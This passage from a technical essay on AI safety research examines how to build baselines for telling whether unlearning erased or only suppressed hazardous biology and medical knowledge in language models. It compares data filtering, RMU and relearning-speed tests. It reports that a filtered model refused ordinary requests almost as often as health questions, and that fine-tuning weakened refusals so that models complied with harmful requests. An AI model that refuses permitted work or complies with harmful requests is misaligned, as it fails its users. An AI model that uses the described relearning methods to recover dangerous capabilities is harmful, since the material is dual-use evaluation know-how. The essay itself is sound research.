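| NPO | 19% | 81% | 62 | 77% |
| NPO, adjusted | 25% | 98% | 73 | 97% |
| RMU | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| RMU, adjusted | 1% | 99% | 98 | 99% |
| UNDIAL | 39% | 82% | 43 | 70% |
| UNDIAL, adjusted | 38% | 98% | 60 | 97% |

Given the passage, each adjusted model corrected 97% to 99% of the answers it had gotten wrong without it, so the models used the passage about equally well. Their gains ranged from 60 to 98 points mainly because they differed in how many questions they could answer without the passage.

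The gain from the passage can't replace the two scores used to calculate it. Ordinary RMU gained nothing, and neither would a model that already knew every answer, but without the passage RMU scored 0% and the other model would score 100%.

If a model corrects only a small share of its misses when given the passage, something may be interfering with its use of the subject, especially if it reads passages on other subjects well. A high share is much less informative. The adjusted RMU model got 1% right without the passage and 99% with it. We would expect the same from a competent reader who had never heard of these authors, but the model had learned about them before unlearning.

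## How filtering changes the rest of the model

An experimenter can't remove the target from the training data without changing something else. Filters also remove harmless text, and other text has to replace what they remove. The filtered and unfiltered models come from separate training runs, and no two runs turn out exactly alike. Any of these differences can change the baseline's score on the target.

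### The harmless text a filter removes

On the broadest test set that O'Brien and colleagues used, their word list had a precision of 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Its precision on the actual web collection was probably much lower. Target documents made up 36% of the test set but perhaps 1% of the collection, and a filter makes more false alarms when there is less to find. Llama 3.3 70B's labels put only 11.4% of the flagged web documents on the target. The word list removed 8.42% of the collection, or about 34.5 million documents, so the number of harmless ones among them was roughly

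34.5 million × (1 − 0.114) ≈ 30.6 million

That is nearly eight harmless documents for every one on the target subject. The true ratio may be higher, because the researchers told Llama to count borderline documents as target material.

The filters removed harmless documents on some subjects more than others, and many were about the COVID-19 pandemic. Even the weak filter removed a news report on oil prices, an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled in 2020 and a programmer's question about protecting source code. Most of the documents removed from the final training mixture came from its academic collection, typically papers on biomedicine, public health and virology. The strong filter removed about 8.3 million documents from that mixture. If four in five were academic, it removed about a fifth of the mixture's 31 million papers and abstracts. The filtered model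 was therefore trained on less of the scientific prose that would help with any biology exam.

Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so removing whole documents also discards a lot of nonmedical text. Filtering individual tokens keeps most of that text. In their 521-million-parameter models, token filtering could worsen predictions of medical text as much as document filtering did, with less damage to predictions of biology text.

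### Three ways to match the pair

After filtering, the experimenter has to decide what to keep equal between the two models. One option is to train both on the same number of tokens, as O'Brien and colleagues did by repeating a little of the data. If the removed web documents were of average length, a filtered model was trained on 458 billion tokens once and then on 42 billion of them again. That much repetition probably does little harm. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites earlier work in which returns diminished only after about four passes. But the filtered model was still trained on fewer different documents, and every remaining subject made up a larger share of its training.

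Adding fresh documents avoids the repetition, but the choice of documents matters. O'Brien and colleagues used documents that the word list had flagged and the classifier had then cleared in the final mixture for their weakly filtered model, to keep the amount of science about the same. This helps preserve general ability, but documents that nearly failed the filter are also more likely than most to teach something useful for the target, which could raise the baseline.

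A second option is to give both models the same number of unique documents, either by adding new ones to the filtered set or by deleting random ones from the unfiltered set. The two sets could still contain different amounts of text. Long documents are more likely to contain two listed terms, so the removed documents were probably longer than average. If they were twice the average length, 8.42% of the documents would hold 16.8% of the tokens, and replacing them one for one with documents of average length would leave the filtered model with 8.4% less text. Random deletion has the further drawback of removing some target documents from the unfiltered model's data.

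The experimenter can also match general test scores, for example by training one model for longer until the two are level. This comes closest to equalising general ability, but it leaves the models with different amounts of training and can widen the gap in neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues' weakly filtered model had the equivalent of 10% more computation on general articles but 7% less on medicine, chemistry and environment. Suppose an experimenter shortened its training to cancel the general advantage. If both ratios stayed the same, its deficit in the neighbouring subjects would grow to

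1 − 0.93 / 1.10 ≈ 15%

For an elicitation test on biology, a 15% deficit in medicine and chemistry could matter more than a 10% advantage in culture and geography.

No matching rule removes chance variation between training runs. Two models trained on identical data will differ if they start from different random weights or see the documents in a different order. Reusing the same random seed doesn't remove all of this variation, because deleting documents changes the contents of almost every later training batch. Measuring the variation requires repeated runs, but O'Brien and colleagues report only one for each filter. Repeats are expensive, since each run took about 15,600 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

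### General test scores

O'Brien and colleagues compared their models on four general tests. MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it judges how an everyday situation is likely to continue.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
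| MMLU | 45.70% | 44.74% | −0.96 |
| PIQA | 76.55% | 76.66% | +0.11 |
| LAMBADA | 51.87% | 54.10% | +2.23 |
| HellaSwag | 55.22% | 55.84% | +0.62 |
| Average | 57.34% | 57.84% | +0.50 |

Filtering slightly raised the model's average score, but without LAMBADA the average would have fallen slightly, and the LAMBADA comparison is unreliable. Elsewhere, the same paper gives the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 47.08%, which would put the weakly filtered model about 7 points ahead instead of 2. The four models with different combinations of strong and weak filtering scored between 47.29% and 54.05%. With only one run each, we can't tell how much of that spread is due to the filters rather than chance.

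The MMLU difference is small enough to be sampling error, since the test has roughly 14,000 questions and the 95% margin on a difference between two models is about 1.2 points if their errors are independent. The strong filter had a larger effect. In the comparison that includes it, MMLU fell from 44.92% to 43.21%, or 1.71 points. Some loss is expected, because MMLU includes virology, medical genetics, and high school and college biology. But if those four subjects accounted for the whole drop, and all subjects counted equally, each would have had to lose an average of

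1.71 × 57 / 4 ≈ 24 points

A loss that large would bring a model that scored 50% on the four subjects down to guessing. It seems more likely that scores in other subjects fell a little too, or that this run happened to turn out slightly worse. O'Brien and colleagues also used a version of MMLU without those subjects and saw no apparent net loss of ability outside biology. But a small loss spread over many subjects would be hard to spot in a comparison of single runs.

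An average can also hide a serious loss in a few subjects. If a filter lowered a model's scores by 5 points on each of those four subjects and changed nothing elsewhere, the model's MMLU average would fall by only 0.35 points. Rathi and Radford therefore reported biology separately. Their token-filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on MMLU's biology questions, with no noticeable loss in other sciences or outside science. This is a fairly clean result for a medical filter, but a medical baseline needs to keep biology more than any other subject.

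None of the four tests measures how well a model reads a research abstract or what it knows about the economy in 2020, although the filters removed a good deal of text relevant to both. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much data may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

### How much the discarded text is worth

Mohri and colleagues studied whether models benefit from text that filters normally discard. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens of raw web text and made five filtered versions, using common quality rules that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They then trained models of several sizes on the raw text and each filtered version, often repeating the same text many times. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text, however long it trained. Among models with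 at least 330 million parameters, those trained on the raw text eventually had the lowest prediction error on other collections of web and educational text.

When Mohri and colleagues added web documents with all their words in random order to the training data, even these usually improved the 330-million-parameter model, given enough training. They suggest that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together, so the model can learn that the two are connected.

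These filters select for quality instead of subject and remove far more text than a typical subject filter. A model with 1 billion parameters also needed about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens before the raw text outperformed a standard filtered version. The *Deep Ignorance* models made little more than one pass through 500 billion tokens, so I wouldn't expect the same effect to be large there.

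A subject filter that does no visible general harm to a small model might still harm a much larger one. A large model that trains repeatedly on limited data could have learned from the text the filter removed, and training again on the remaining text may not make up for the loss. The web collection that O'Brien and colleagues used had also already been through a strict quality filter, so the harmless documents they discarded were probably more useful for training than average web text.

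### Ignorance or an unfamiliar exam

The filter might also have removed a lot of exam-style text, and the filtered model might then score poorly on the target because it was unused to multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with the roughly 36 million tokens of multiple-choice practice described earlier.

| Test | Unfiltered, before | Unfiltered, after | Weak filter, before | Weak filter, after |
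|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (robust questions) | 43.55% | 45.62% | 33.87% | 35.83% |
| MMLU | 45.70% | 43.57% | 44.74% | 41.58% |
| LAMBADA | 51.87% | 61.58% | 54.10% | 61.73% |

Practice with the format barely changed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on the target, which went from 9.7 points to 9.8. If unfamiliarity with the format had been holding the filtered model back, practice should have narrowed the gap. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's lower score most likely reflects a lack of knowledge. They attribute the models' familiarity with the format to the final training mixture, which contained 8.4 billion tokens of instruction-following examples, many of them multiple-choice.

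The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment is less precise than the two nearly equal gains suggest. If practice changed whether each model was right on one question in five, the difference between the two gains would have a 95% margin of error of about 4 points with 868 questions. Unfamiliarity could then explain up to about 4 points of the gap, but it couldn't plausibly explain all of it.

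The practice also lowered both models' MMLU scores, even though the examples came from MMLU's own training set, and the filtered model lost a point more than the unfiltered one. If the practice lowered the target scores in a similar way, learning the format helped both models by more than 2 points, and perhaps helped the filtered one by a point more. Scores on LAMBADA rose by 8 to 10 points, which is another reason not to read much into small differences on that test.

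A larger uncertainty is which knowledge the filtered model lacks. The filter removed harmless biomedical papers along with the target, and those papers may also have helped the unfiltered model on the exam. Multiple-choice practice can't replace them. Using the weak filter throughout training instead of the strong one kept many harmless documents and raised MMLU from 43.21% to 43.91%. The score on the robust questions hardly changed, at 35.25% against 35.37%, so the extra documents evidently didn't help much with the target.

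That comparison is inconclusive because the weak filter's classifier had such a low threshold that harmless biology closely resembling the target was probably missing from both models. The practice experiment suggests that the gap comes mainly from ignorance of biology, but it can't show how much of that ignorance is confined to the target knowledge.

### Side effects on behaviour

Filtering can also change how a model generalises from later training. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse health questions, repeating the training with three random seeds. The model pretrained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Neither form of token filtering caused this problem. The token-filtered model that had seen medical words but had not been trained to predict them refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model.

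The model trained with placeholders may have relied on separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This is harder for a document-filtered model, which has seen many medical words in the remaining documents without learning much medicine. That may partly explain why it was bad at distinguishing the requests it should refuse from ordinary ones. But when the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests. It could evidently tell the two kinds of request apart, so its earlier mistakes depended partly on the form of the refusal.

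Filtering can also make a model too willing to comply with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for safety and compared a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on all of it with one trained only on text in the safest category. Both models then learned to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on school maths problems weakened their refusals. Afterwards, the model trained on all the text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the filtered model complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues think the filtered model failed to learn how to respond to unsafe material because it had never seen any. A 5-point difference between two models could also come from chance or from the loss of other useful text.

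These side effects can distort an elicitation test that involves fine-tuning. Suppose the fine-tuning examples teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. A document-filtered baseline might start giving that response to questions it could have answered, and its score would fall even though its knowledge hadn't changed. An experimenter can detect this by counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

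### When a weaker model looks more ignorant

If filtering also weakens the model in general, the baseline scores lower than it would if it lacked only the target knowledge. The experimenter then overestimates how much the unfiltered model knows about the target. The correction for guessing used earlier gave an estimate of about 13% for the share of robust questions whose answers the unfiltered model knew from the removed text.

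Suppose that 1 point of the strongly filtered model's shortfall came from weaker reading or reasoning. A baseline without that deficit would have scored 35.68%, and the estimate would be

(0.4320 − 0.3568) / (1 − 0.3568) ≈ 11.7%

This correction is small, but the same deficit matters much more when the two models' scores are close. In Chen and colleagues' weapons experiment, the scores were only 2.9 points apart, and the estimate is 4.2%. If 1 point of that gap came from a difference in general ability, the estimate would fall by a third, to 2.8%. A loss of general ability too small to be significant on their harmless tests could still be large compared with that gap.

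The effect on learning speed can be much larger, because each further improvement usually takes more text than the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a baseline starts at 40% on the target and gains 3 points each time the amount of target text in fine-tuning doubles. To reach 70%, it needs

(70 − 40) / 3 = 10 doublings

Now suppose that a general deficit lowers its starting score to 38% and its gain per doubling to 2.8 points. It needs

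(70 − 38) / 2.8 ≈ 11.4 doublings

The extra 1.4 doublings mean about 2.7 times as much text. The weaker baseline has no less knowledge of the target, but it appears much further from learning it. A model with normal general ability that had never learned the target would seem to learn suspiciously fast compared with this baseline, so an experimenter could mistake its progress for elicitation.

The error can also go the other way. If the replacement text makes a filtered model better at reading or reasoning, it will score higher and learn faster than it should, and the unfiltered model will seem to know less about the target than it does. Shilov and colleagues' filtered models did improve on general articles, so an experimenter can't assume that filtering always weakens a model. General test scores also don't show how much a change in ability affects learning speed. Measuring that would require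 models that differ in general ability but know equally little about the target, such as the filtered model and a smaller or less thoroughly trained version of it.

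## Relearning speed as evidence of prior knowledge

A suppressed model and a filtered one can give equally bad answers about the target, so researchers often measure how fast a model learns. They fine-tune it on text about the target and record its relearning budget, the number of tokens it needs to reach the unfiltered model's level. They interpret slow recovery as new learning and fast recovery as elicitation of existing knowledge, because a small amount of text can't contain a whole subject.

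This reading depends on what fine-tuning does to a skill. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked mostly with small networks whose skills they could inspect. They took a network that could count how often one letter occurs in a string and fine-tuned it to count a second letter. In the fine-tuning examples, the second letter always occurred a fixed number of times more than the first, so the network could get every answer right by adding that number to its count of the first letter, without learning to count the second.

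Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an intact skill a wrapper. They found that fine-tuning usually produced a wrapper when the network already had a relevant skill, often in just a few weights or neurons. Removing those weights or neurons restored the old skill, and so did a few steps of training on the original task. They saw the same pattern in language models trained on short children's stories. Models trained to drop a story feature regained it faster than a control model that had never seen the feature.

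The Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues gave the same result. In both experiments, though, the researchers already knew each model's history. To classify a model of unknown history by how fast it learns, they would also have to assume that learning speed depends mainly on prior knowledge.

### How much text filtered models need

Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on an equal mix of biology and other articles until each one predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. One was a copy of the unfiltered model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed with the unlearning method RMU. This model caught up within 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model, trained without biology articles, needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered one, trained without neighbouring subjects either, needed 92 million. This gap of 6.5 to 7 times would leave plenty of room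 for a cutoff between the suppressed model and the filtered ones.

Rathi and Radford ran a similar test on medicine with 1.8-billion-parameter models and found a much smaller gap. The model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as their RMU model. The model that had seen medical words but had not learned to predict them needed 3 times as many as the RMU model, and the one trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many.

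O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens, two passes through the papers that had guided their filter, and the models still scored below the unfiltered model. By contrast, Glarou and Jaggi report that a 1-billion-parameter model filtered for medicine caught up after 0.10 million tokens. The two token counts differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

It helps to compare each budget with the amount of target text that the filtered model had missed.

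| Experiment | Target text the unfiltered model read | Target text in fine-tuning | Did the filtered model catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues (weak filter) | about 137M tokens | 85M tokens | Yes |
| O'Brien and colleagues | about 4.7B tokens | 305M tokens | No |
| Glarou and Jaggi | about 1B tokens | 0.10M tokens | Yes |

The first figure is 3.7% of a 3.7-billion-token Wikipedia collection. The second is the earlier estimate of 3.9 million target documents multiplied by their average length. The third is the most medical 5% of roughly 20 billion training tokens.

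The first two rows are consistent with each other. One model caught up after reading slightly more than half as much biology as it had missed, and the other fell short after reading about a fifteenth as much. In the third row, the model caught up after reading a ten-thousandth as much as it had missed. That is about 16 research papers at the average length in O'Brien and colleagues' collection, which is too few to learn medicine from.

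The likely explanation is the target error that the filtered models had to reach. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their models on educational web pages but fine-tuned them and measured their error on papers from PubMed, a medical archive. They took the target from the unfiltered model without fine-tuning it on such papers, so part of its error probably came from unfamiliarity with how researchers write. A filtered model could reach the same average error by getting used to the citations and stock phrases, while still predicting the medical content worse. Shilov and colleagues drew their relearning text from the same encyclopedia as their pretraining text, so their models had little new style to learn and had to close the gap by learning biology.

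The same effect may have narrowed the gap in Rathi and Radford's experiment, which also went from educational web pages to PubMed. If a suppressed model and a filtered one can both make most of the required improvement by learning a style, they will need similar amounts of training regardless of how much medical knowledge each has. Rathi and Radford removed unrelated words from their medical test text, which should reduce the effect. O'Brien and colleagues measured accuracy on exam questions, where familiarity with the style of papers helps much less.

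The choice of filter also affects relearning speed. A document filter leaves medical fragments in other documents, so the resulting model starts with some medical knowledge. The placeholder model has to use some of its long training budget to learn medical vocabulary that the other models picked up in passing. The factor of 13 therefore overstates how much more medicine it had to learn.

Training settings also affect the count. Rathi and Radford chose the learning rate (the size of each training update) that let each model catch up fastest, and so did Glarou and Jaggi. O'Brien and colleagues used a single rate for all their models, and a better one might have let them catch up sooner. An experimenter also can't apply a ratio from one model size to another. In Rathi and Radford's results, larger models needed less relearning relative to their pretraining, and this amount fell faster with size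 for suppressed models than for filtered ones.

### A bad start can hide a short distance

Rathi and Radford's RMU model started with the worst predictions on medical text but caught up before any of the filtered models. Its initial error was 10.73, about three times that of the placeholder model and close to the ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5 it would get by spreading probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The error then fell steeply within a couple of training steps.

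Glarou and Jaggi give an even clearer example, using two small models they trained to predict medical text badly. The models differed only in how the training software kept track of past updates. One model's error on medical text was 0.47 higher than an unfiltered model's, and the other's was 10.99 higher. Yet their relearning budgets were almost the same, at 1.66 and 1.62 times that of a model with filtering alone. Nearly all of the second model's extra error disappeared in the first few steps of relearning.

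A sharp early drop in error during retraining suggests that some knowledge is still intact, and the whole learning curve is more informative than the retraining budget. Shilov and colleagues confined a model's biology knowledge to a small part of the network and then deleted it. When retrained, the model at first improved faster than a filtered model with similar general ability, and then the two followed the same path. The researchers suspect that their method erased some of the knowledge only superficially and the rest more deeply. But a model can also improve quickly at first because it is adjusting to a new style of text, so the curve alone can't show whether any knowledge remained.

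### Slower than a model that never learned

In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi reported relearning budgets for DETER, their method of interrupting pretraining to train a model against the removed medical documents. The model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens to catch up, while the DETER model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The ratio was lower for smaller models, falling to 3 at 113 million parameters. Applying RMU to the finished filtered model raised its budget only to 0.15 million tokens.

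If slow relearning measured ignorance, the DETER model would know far less medicine than a model that never learned the subject. The training against medicine may well have erased some knowledge that had leaked through the filter. But a shortage of leaked knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the delay, because filtering individual medical tokens, which stops most of that leakage, raised the budget only to 0.23 million. The DETER model is also the only one of these filtered models whose pretraining used the removed documents, although the aim was to predict them badly.

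Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the cause is less remaining knowledge or a different internal organisation. They pretrained each model only once, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but the advantage appeared at all four model sizes. All the budgets are small, since even 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens.

A model that once learned the target can also take longer to relearn it than a model that never learned it takes to learn it for the first time. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) trained a very small language model on a classification task until it scored 92%. They then used further training to remove the skill, which brought accuracy down to 53%, close to guessing. This model needed 252 steps on average to recover. A version that had never trained on the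 task needed only 75, although it was worse at the other material the researchers wanted to preserve. Anyone judging by relearning speed would have wrongly concluded that the second model was the one that had previously learned the task.

This is the opposite of what Jain and colleagues found, probably because the two teams hid the skill differently. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to leave a skill in place with a wrapper around it. Scrubbing can leave the weights in a state that makes further training slow, and this slowdown can outweigh the head start from prior knowledge.

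### Why missing information doesn't set the speed

In an October 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues also explain why this can happen. They measure what a model retains by mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a developer draws a set of harmful documents at random, independently of everything else, and keeps it out of training. The finished weights then reveal nothing about which documents were in the set, so the mutual information is zero. The model may still learn quickly from those documents.

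Fast relearning doesn't prove that a model had prior knowledge. Suppose a model receives an input x that is either +1 or −1, and the right answer is x itself. The model outputs a × x, and a starts at 0, so its output is always 0 and carries no information about the right answer. The training error is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 therefore moves a to 1, and the model then gets every answer right. It had no knowledge of the answer, but its structure was already suited to the task. Similarly, a language model whose training data was filtered to exclude a subject can learn that subject quickly if it has already learned a neighbouring one well.

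The other part of the argument concerns how a network stores what it computes. Suppose a model outputs a × b × x. The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same output for every input, so no exam could tell them apart. Training changes a and b separately, however. For a small step size η, one update changes the product by about

η × error × (a² + b²)

where "error" is the distance from the desired product. The last factor is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. Two models with the same behaviour and the same information thus learn at speeds that differ by a factor of 50.

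Large language models also contain weights that are always multiplied together, so the same network can take many equivalent forms. A guarantee based only on information must set the same minimum learning time for every form, so that minimum can't be longer than the time the fastest form takes. The one-step example shows how short that time can be.

Rosati and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two of the *Deep Ignorance* models on biology exam questions for 293 steps. The unfiltered model first reached 60% on its practice questions after a median of 125 steps, and the strongly filtered model after 150. After the researchers rescaled some of the unfiltered model's weights in a way that left its outputs unchanged, that model needed 225 steps. It then learned more slowly than the filtered model, even though it had been trained on all the biology that the filter removed.

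Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported is an artefact of how the weights were scaled, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. They fine-tuned for 293 steps on questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on papers. A model can also raise its accuracy on practice questions by memorising the answers. On questions held out of training, the unfiltered model finished at 60.0% and the filtered model at 45.3% when neither was rescaled. Rescaling the filtered model to learn faster raised it to 54.0%, which closes more than half of the gap. The rescaled unfiltered model finished at 42.7%, but with three runs per model and a spread of around 5 points, it could have finished below the filtered model that wasn't rescaled by chance. Rosati and colleagues limit the finding to these runs and accept that filtering can still slow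 relearning.

Even if no one deliberately rescales a baseline, smaller differences in weight scale could arise, because separate training runs can leave weights at different scales and RMU alters only a few layers. Training order also matters. When Rosati and colleagues moved a block of target text later in a small language model's training, the model tended to recover the target in fewer steps, so two models trained on exactly the same text can have different relearning budgets.

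### Counting bits instead of tokens

Excess description length estimates how much useful information training puts into a model. Donoway and colleagues calculate it from the whole course of training. Just before the model trains on example i, its error on the correct answer yᵢ to the input xᵢ is

ℓᵢ = −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

This is the number of bits needed to transmit the answer to someone who has an identical copy of the model. An answer with probability 1/4 costs 2 bits, and one with probability 1/2 costs 1. After n examples, the measure is

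excess description length = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L

where L is the finished model's average error on fresh examples. The sum is the length of a message that lets the recipient train the same model step by step. The second term is what the finished model would still need for n new answers.

Suppose that two models start by guessing on four-option questions and both finish with an error of 0.5 bits. Over five examples, one model's errors are 2.0, 1.6, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8 bits, and the other's are 2.0, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Their excess description lengths are

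6.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 4.0 bits

4.2 − 5 × 0.5 = 1.7 bits

The second model needed less than half as much information to reach the same level, which points to elicitation.

Measuring each model against its own final performance removes one weakness of the relearning budget, which takes its target from an unfiltered model that was never trained on the new kind of text. Learning the new style still adds bits, though, and an experimenter would need a baseline model that never learned the subject to find out how many.

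The measure still depends on learning speed. Its definition includes the starting weights and the training procedure, and Donoway and colleagues say that the result depends on the procedure. Rescaling the weights without changing the outputs leaves ℓ₁ the same but changes the later errors. A model that learns the subject slowly accumulates more bits, as if it had been ignorant. The total also means little without the final error, because a model that makes no progress has errors of 2.0 bits throughout and a total of 10 − 5 × 2.0 = 0, the same as a model that knew everything from the start.

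Suppression can also inflate the count through the first batch of training. Training usually proceeds in batches, so the model's error on every example in the first batch is counted before any update. If a suppressed model gives each right answer a probability of one in a million, each question adds about 20 bits, compared with 2 for a model that guesses. A first batch of 100 questions then adds about 2,000 bits, even if a single update restores the hidden knowledge.

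### One model and several verdicts

Suppose a model of unknown history needs 40 million tokens to catch up, and the suppressed model used for comparison needs 13 million. Whether this is evidence of prior knowledge depends on how many tokens a model that never learned the subject would need. Shilov and colleagues' weakly filtered model suggests 85 million. Multiplying 13 million by the ratios from Rathi and Radford's experiments gives 19.5 million for document filtering, 39 million for leaving medical words visible but not training on them, and 169 million for replacing them with placeholders.

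| Baseline's budget | Cutoff halfway between | Verdict at 40M | Cutoff at equal ratios | Verdict at 40M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85M | 49M | Elicitation | 33M | New learning |
| 19.5M | 16M | New learning | 16M | New learning |
| 39M | 26M | New learning | 23M | New learning |
| 169M | 91M | Elicitation | 47M | Elicitation |

The model falls on the elicitation side of a cutoff halfway between the two budgets when the 85-million baseline is used. But it takes twice as long as the 19.5-million baseline, a model that never learned the subject, so it may be hard to train for some other reason. Even with the 85-million baseline, the model falls on the other side of the cutoff if the experimenter measures distance in ratios, which puts the cutoff at √(13 × 85) ≈ 33 million. Ratios are a reasonable choice because each further improvement usually takes more text than the last, but the data don't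 show that they are the correct one.

Leakage reduces the baseline's budget, since a model that has already read some of the target material has less left to learn. If leakage cut the budget from 85 million to 50 million, the halfway cutoff would fall from 49 million to 31.5 million, and the model at 40 million would be reclassified from elicitation to new learning.

Transfer also shortens the budget, but it causes an error only when the baseline has more or less transfer than the unfiltered model would have had without training on the target subject. Too much transfer has the same effect as leakage, while too little slows the baseline and raises the cutoff, so a model learning the subject for the first time can be mistaken for one that already knew it. This error would have been small in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, where removing medicine, chemistry and environment along with biology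 raised the budget from 85 to 92 million tokens, which moves the halfway cutoff by 3.5 million.

A general deficit also slows the baseline, so new learning again passes for elicitation. Shilov and colleagues provide some evidence of the size of this effect. They repeated the test on a version of the weakly filtered model taken 88% of the way through pretraining. It caught up in about as many steps as the model with the deleted biology part, which took 350, whereas the finished version took 325. Without the last eighth of pretraining, the model therefore needed roughly 8% more text. A general advantage would speed up the baseline and make elicitation look more like new learning.

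These errors can cancel out. If a filter misses a lot of target text and also discards a lot of harmless science, the baseline could have a believable token budget only because the two errors offset each other. Improving the baseline also doesn't help if the model under test is itself hard to train. If that model needs 40 million tokens to learn the subject, it might have known nothing about it, or it might have known it well before someone removed that knowledge. Slow relearning is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than fast relearning is of prior knowledge, at least when the fast model clearly outpaces a baseline with the same general ability and the same knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

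## Ways to build and report a better baseline

A baseline's errors can cancel each other out, so a plausible score or relearning budget doesn't show that the baseline is sound. Experimenters have to measure the errors separately, and most available methods deal with only one or two.

### Invented knowledge

The surest way to know that a model was never trained on a fact is to invent the fact. Researchers can write texts about people and places that don't exist, then train two otherwise identical models, one with these texts and one without. The second model's exposure to the invented facts is exactly zero, and researchers don't have to rely on a filter that could miss some of them.

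Bordt and Pawelczyk showed that a matched comparison can take little compute. They fitted ten experiments into one training run of 210 billion tokens by changing 1.8% of the text. The run took 15 days on eight GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. They compared the new model with OLMo-2-1B, whose developers had published its training data and intermediate versions. The new model started from the same random weights and saw the same batches in the same order, apart from the changed text. The researchers had to redo only the last tenth of the OLMo-2-1B run.

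One of the ten experiments used four invented texts, including a policy brief about a government on Mars. A language model paraphrased each text 10,000 times. Every 1,000 training steps, the researchers measured the probability that the model being trained assigned to correct answers about the texts. They then adjusted how many paraphrases they added to keep that probability close to a slowly rising target. By the end they had inserted 26 million tokens, about 6.5 million per text, and the model answered 25% of the factual questions correctly. The researchers were aiming for a modest level of knowledge, so the model could have learned more.

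Another of the experiments shows that a model can have some ability in a subject it was never trained on. Bordt and Pawelczyk added 500,000 artificial school maths problems to one model's training data, then tested both models on new ones, with three worked examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 4.3%. On one-step problems, the model trained on such problems scored 99.6% and the comparison model 39.2%. The comparison model had never seen problems of this kind, but it had learned to read and do arithmetic from other text. On five-step problems, where those skills helped much less, the scores were 51.5% and 5.8%.

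A model usually can't work out invented facts, such as the foreign policy of a Martian government, from the rest of its training data. Invented facts are therefore good for checking whether an elicitation test gives correct results. But a baseline score from them would be too low for a real subject like biology, much of which a model can work out from chemistry and medicine.

Links to other knowledge can also get in by accident. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted made-up biographies in which the names suited each person's nationality. A model that never saw a biography could often guess the nationality from the name, but not the random identification code in the same text. One proposal is to plant links on purpose by inventing two languages that share some grammar and vocabulary. Training a model on only one of them would show how much of the other it could work out.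 Even a carefully designed language, though, would have fewer links to the rest of the training data than a real one.

Combining experiments in one run works only if they don't affect one another. To check this, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on one experiment's data, and measured the outcomes of all the others. They repeated this for each experiment and found no significant effects. The same check did detect overlap between standard benchmarks, as training on the answers to an easy science test raised scores on a harder version by 6.2 points. The experiments also had little effect on the model's general ability. It scored 55.15% on 10,000 benchmark questions outside the experiments, against 55.51% for the comparison model.

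The researchers warn that when several experiments share a training run, one that changes a large part of the data could disturb the others. Ten teams could use the same run to insert invented facts, but probably not to each remove a different science from the data.

### A curve in place of a zero point

Experimenters can also vary how many times they insert a text into the training data. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. Because the assignment was random, the texts that appeared 0 times are a fair comparison for the rest. The models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies was spread through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. They could also forget texts that appeared only early in training. The number of inserted tokens therefore means little unless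 the report also gives the size of the training set and when in training the model saw the text.

For a real subject, the experimenter can train a series of models on filtered data plus known amounts of target text. Shilov and colleagues did this with children's stories, adding different amounts of Spanish to a fixed set of English. The resulting curve relates the amount of Spanish to the error in predicting it. The experimenter can then look up any other model's error on the curve to find its equivalent exposure, the amount of Spanish that would have produced the same error in ordinary training.

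They used the curve to evaluate Selective Gradient Masking, their alternative to filtering. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish carried no label. The finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio leakage, in a narrower sense than the usual one:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

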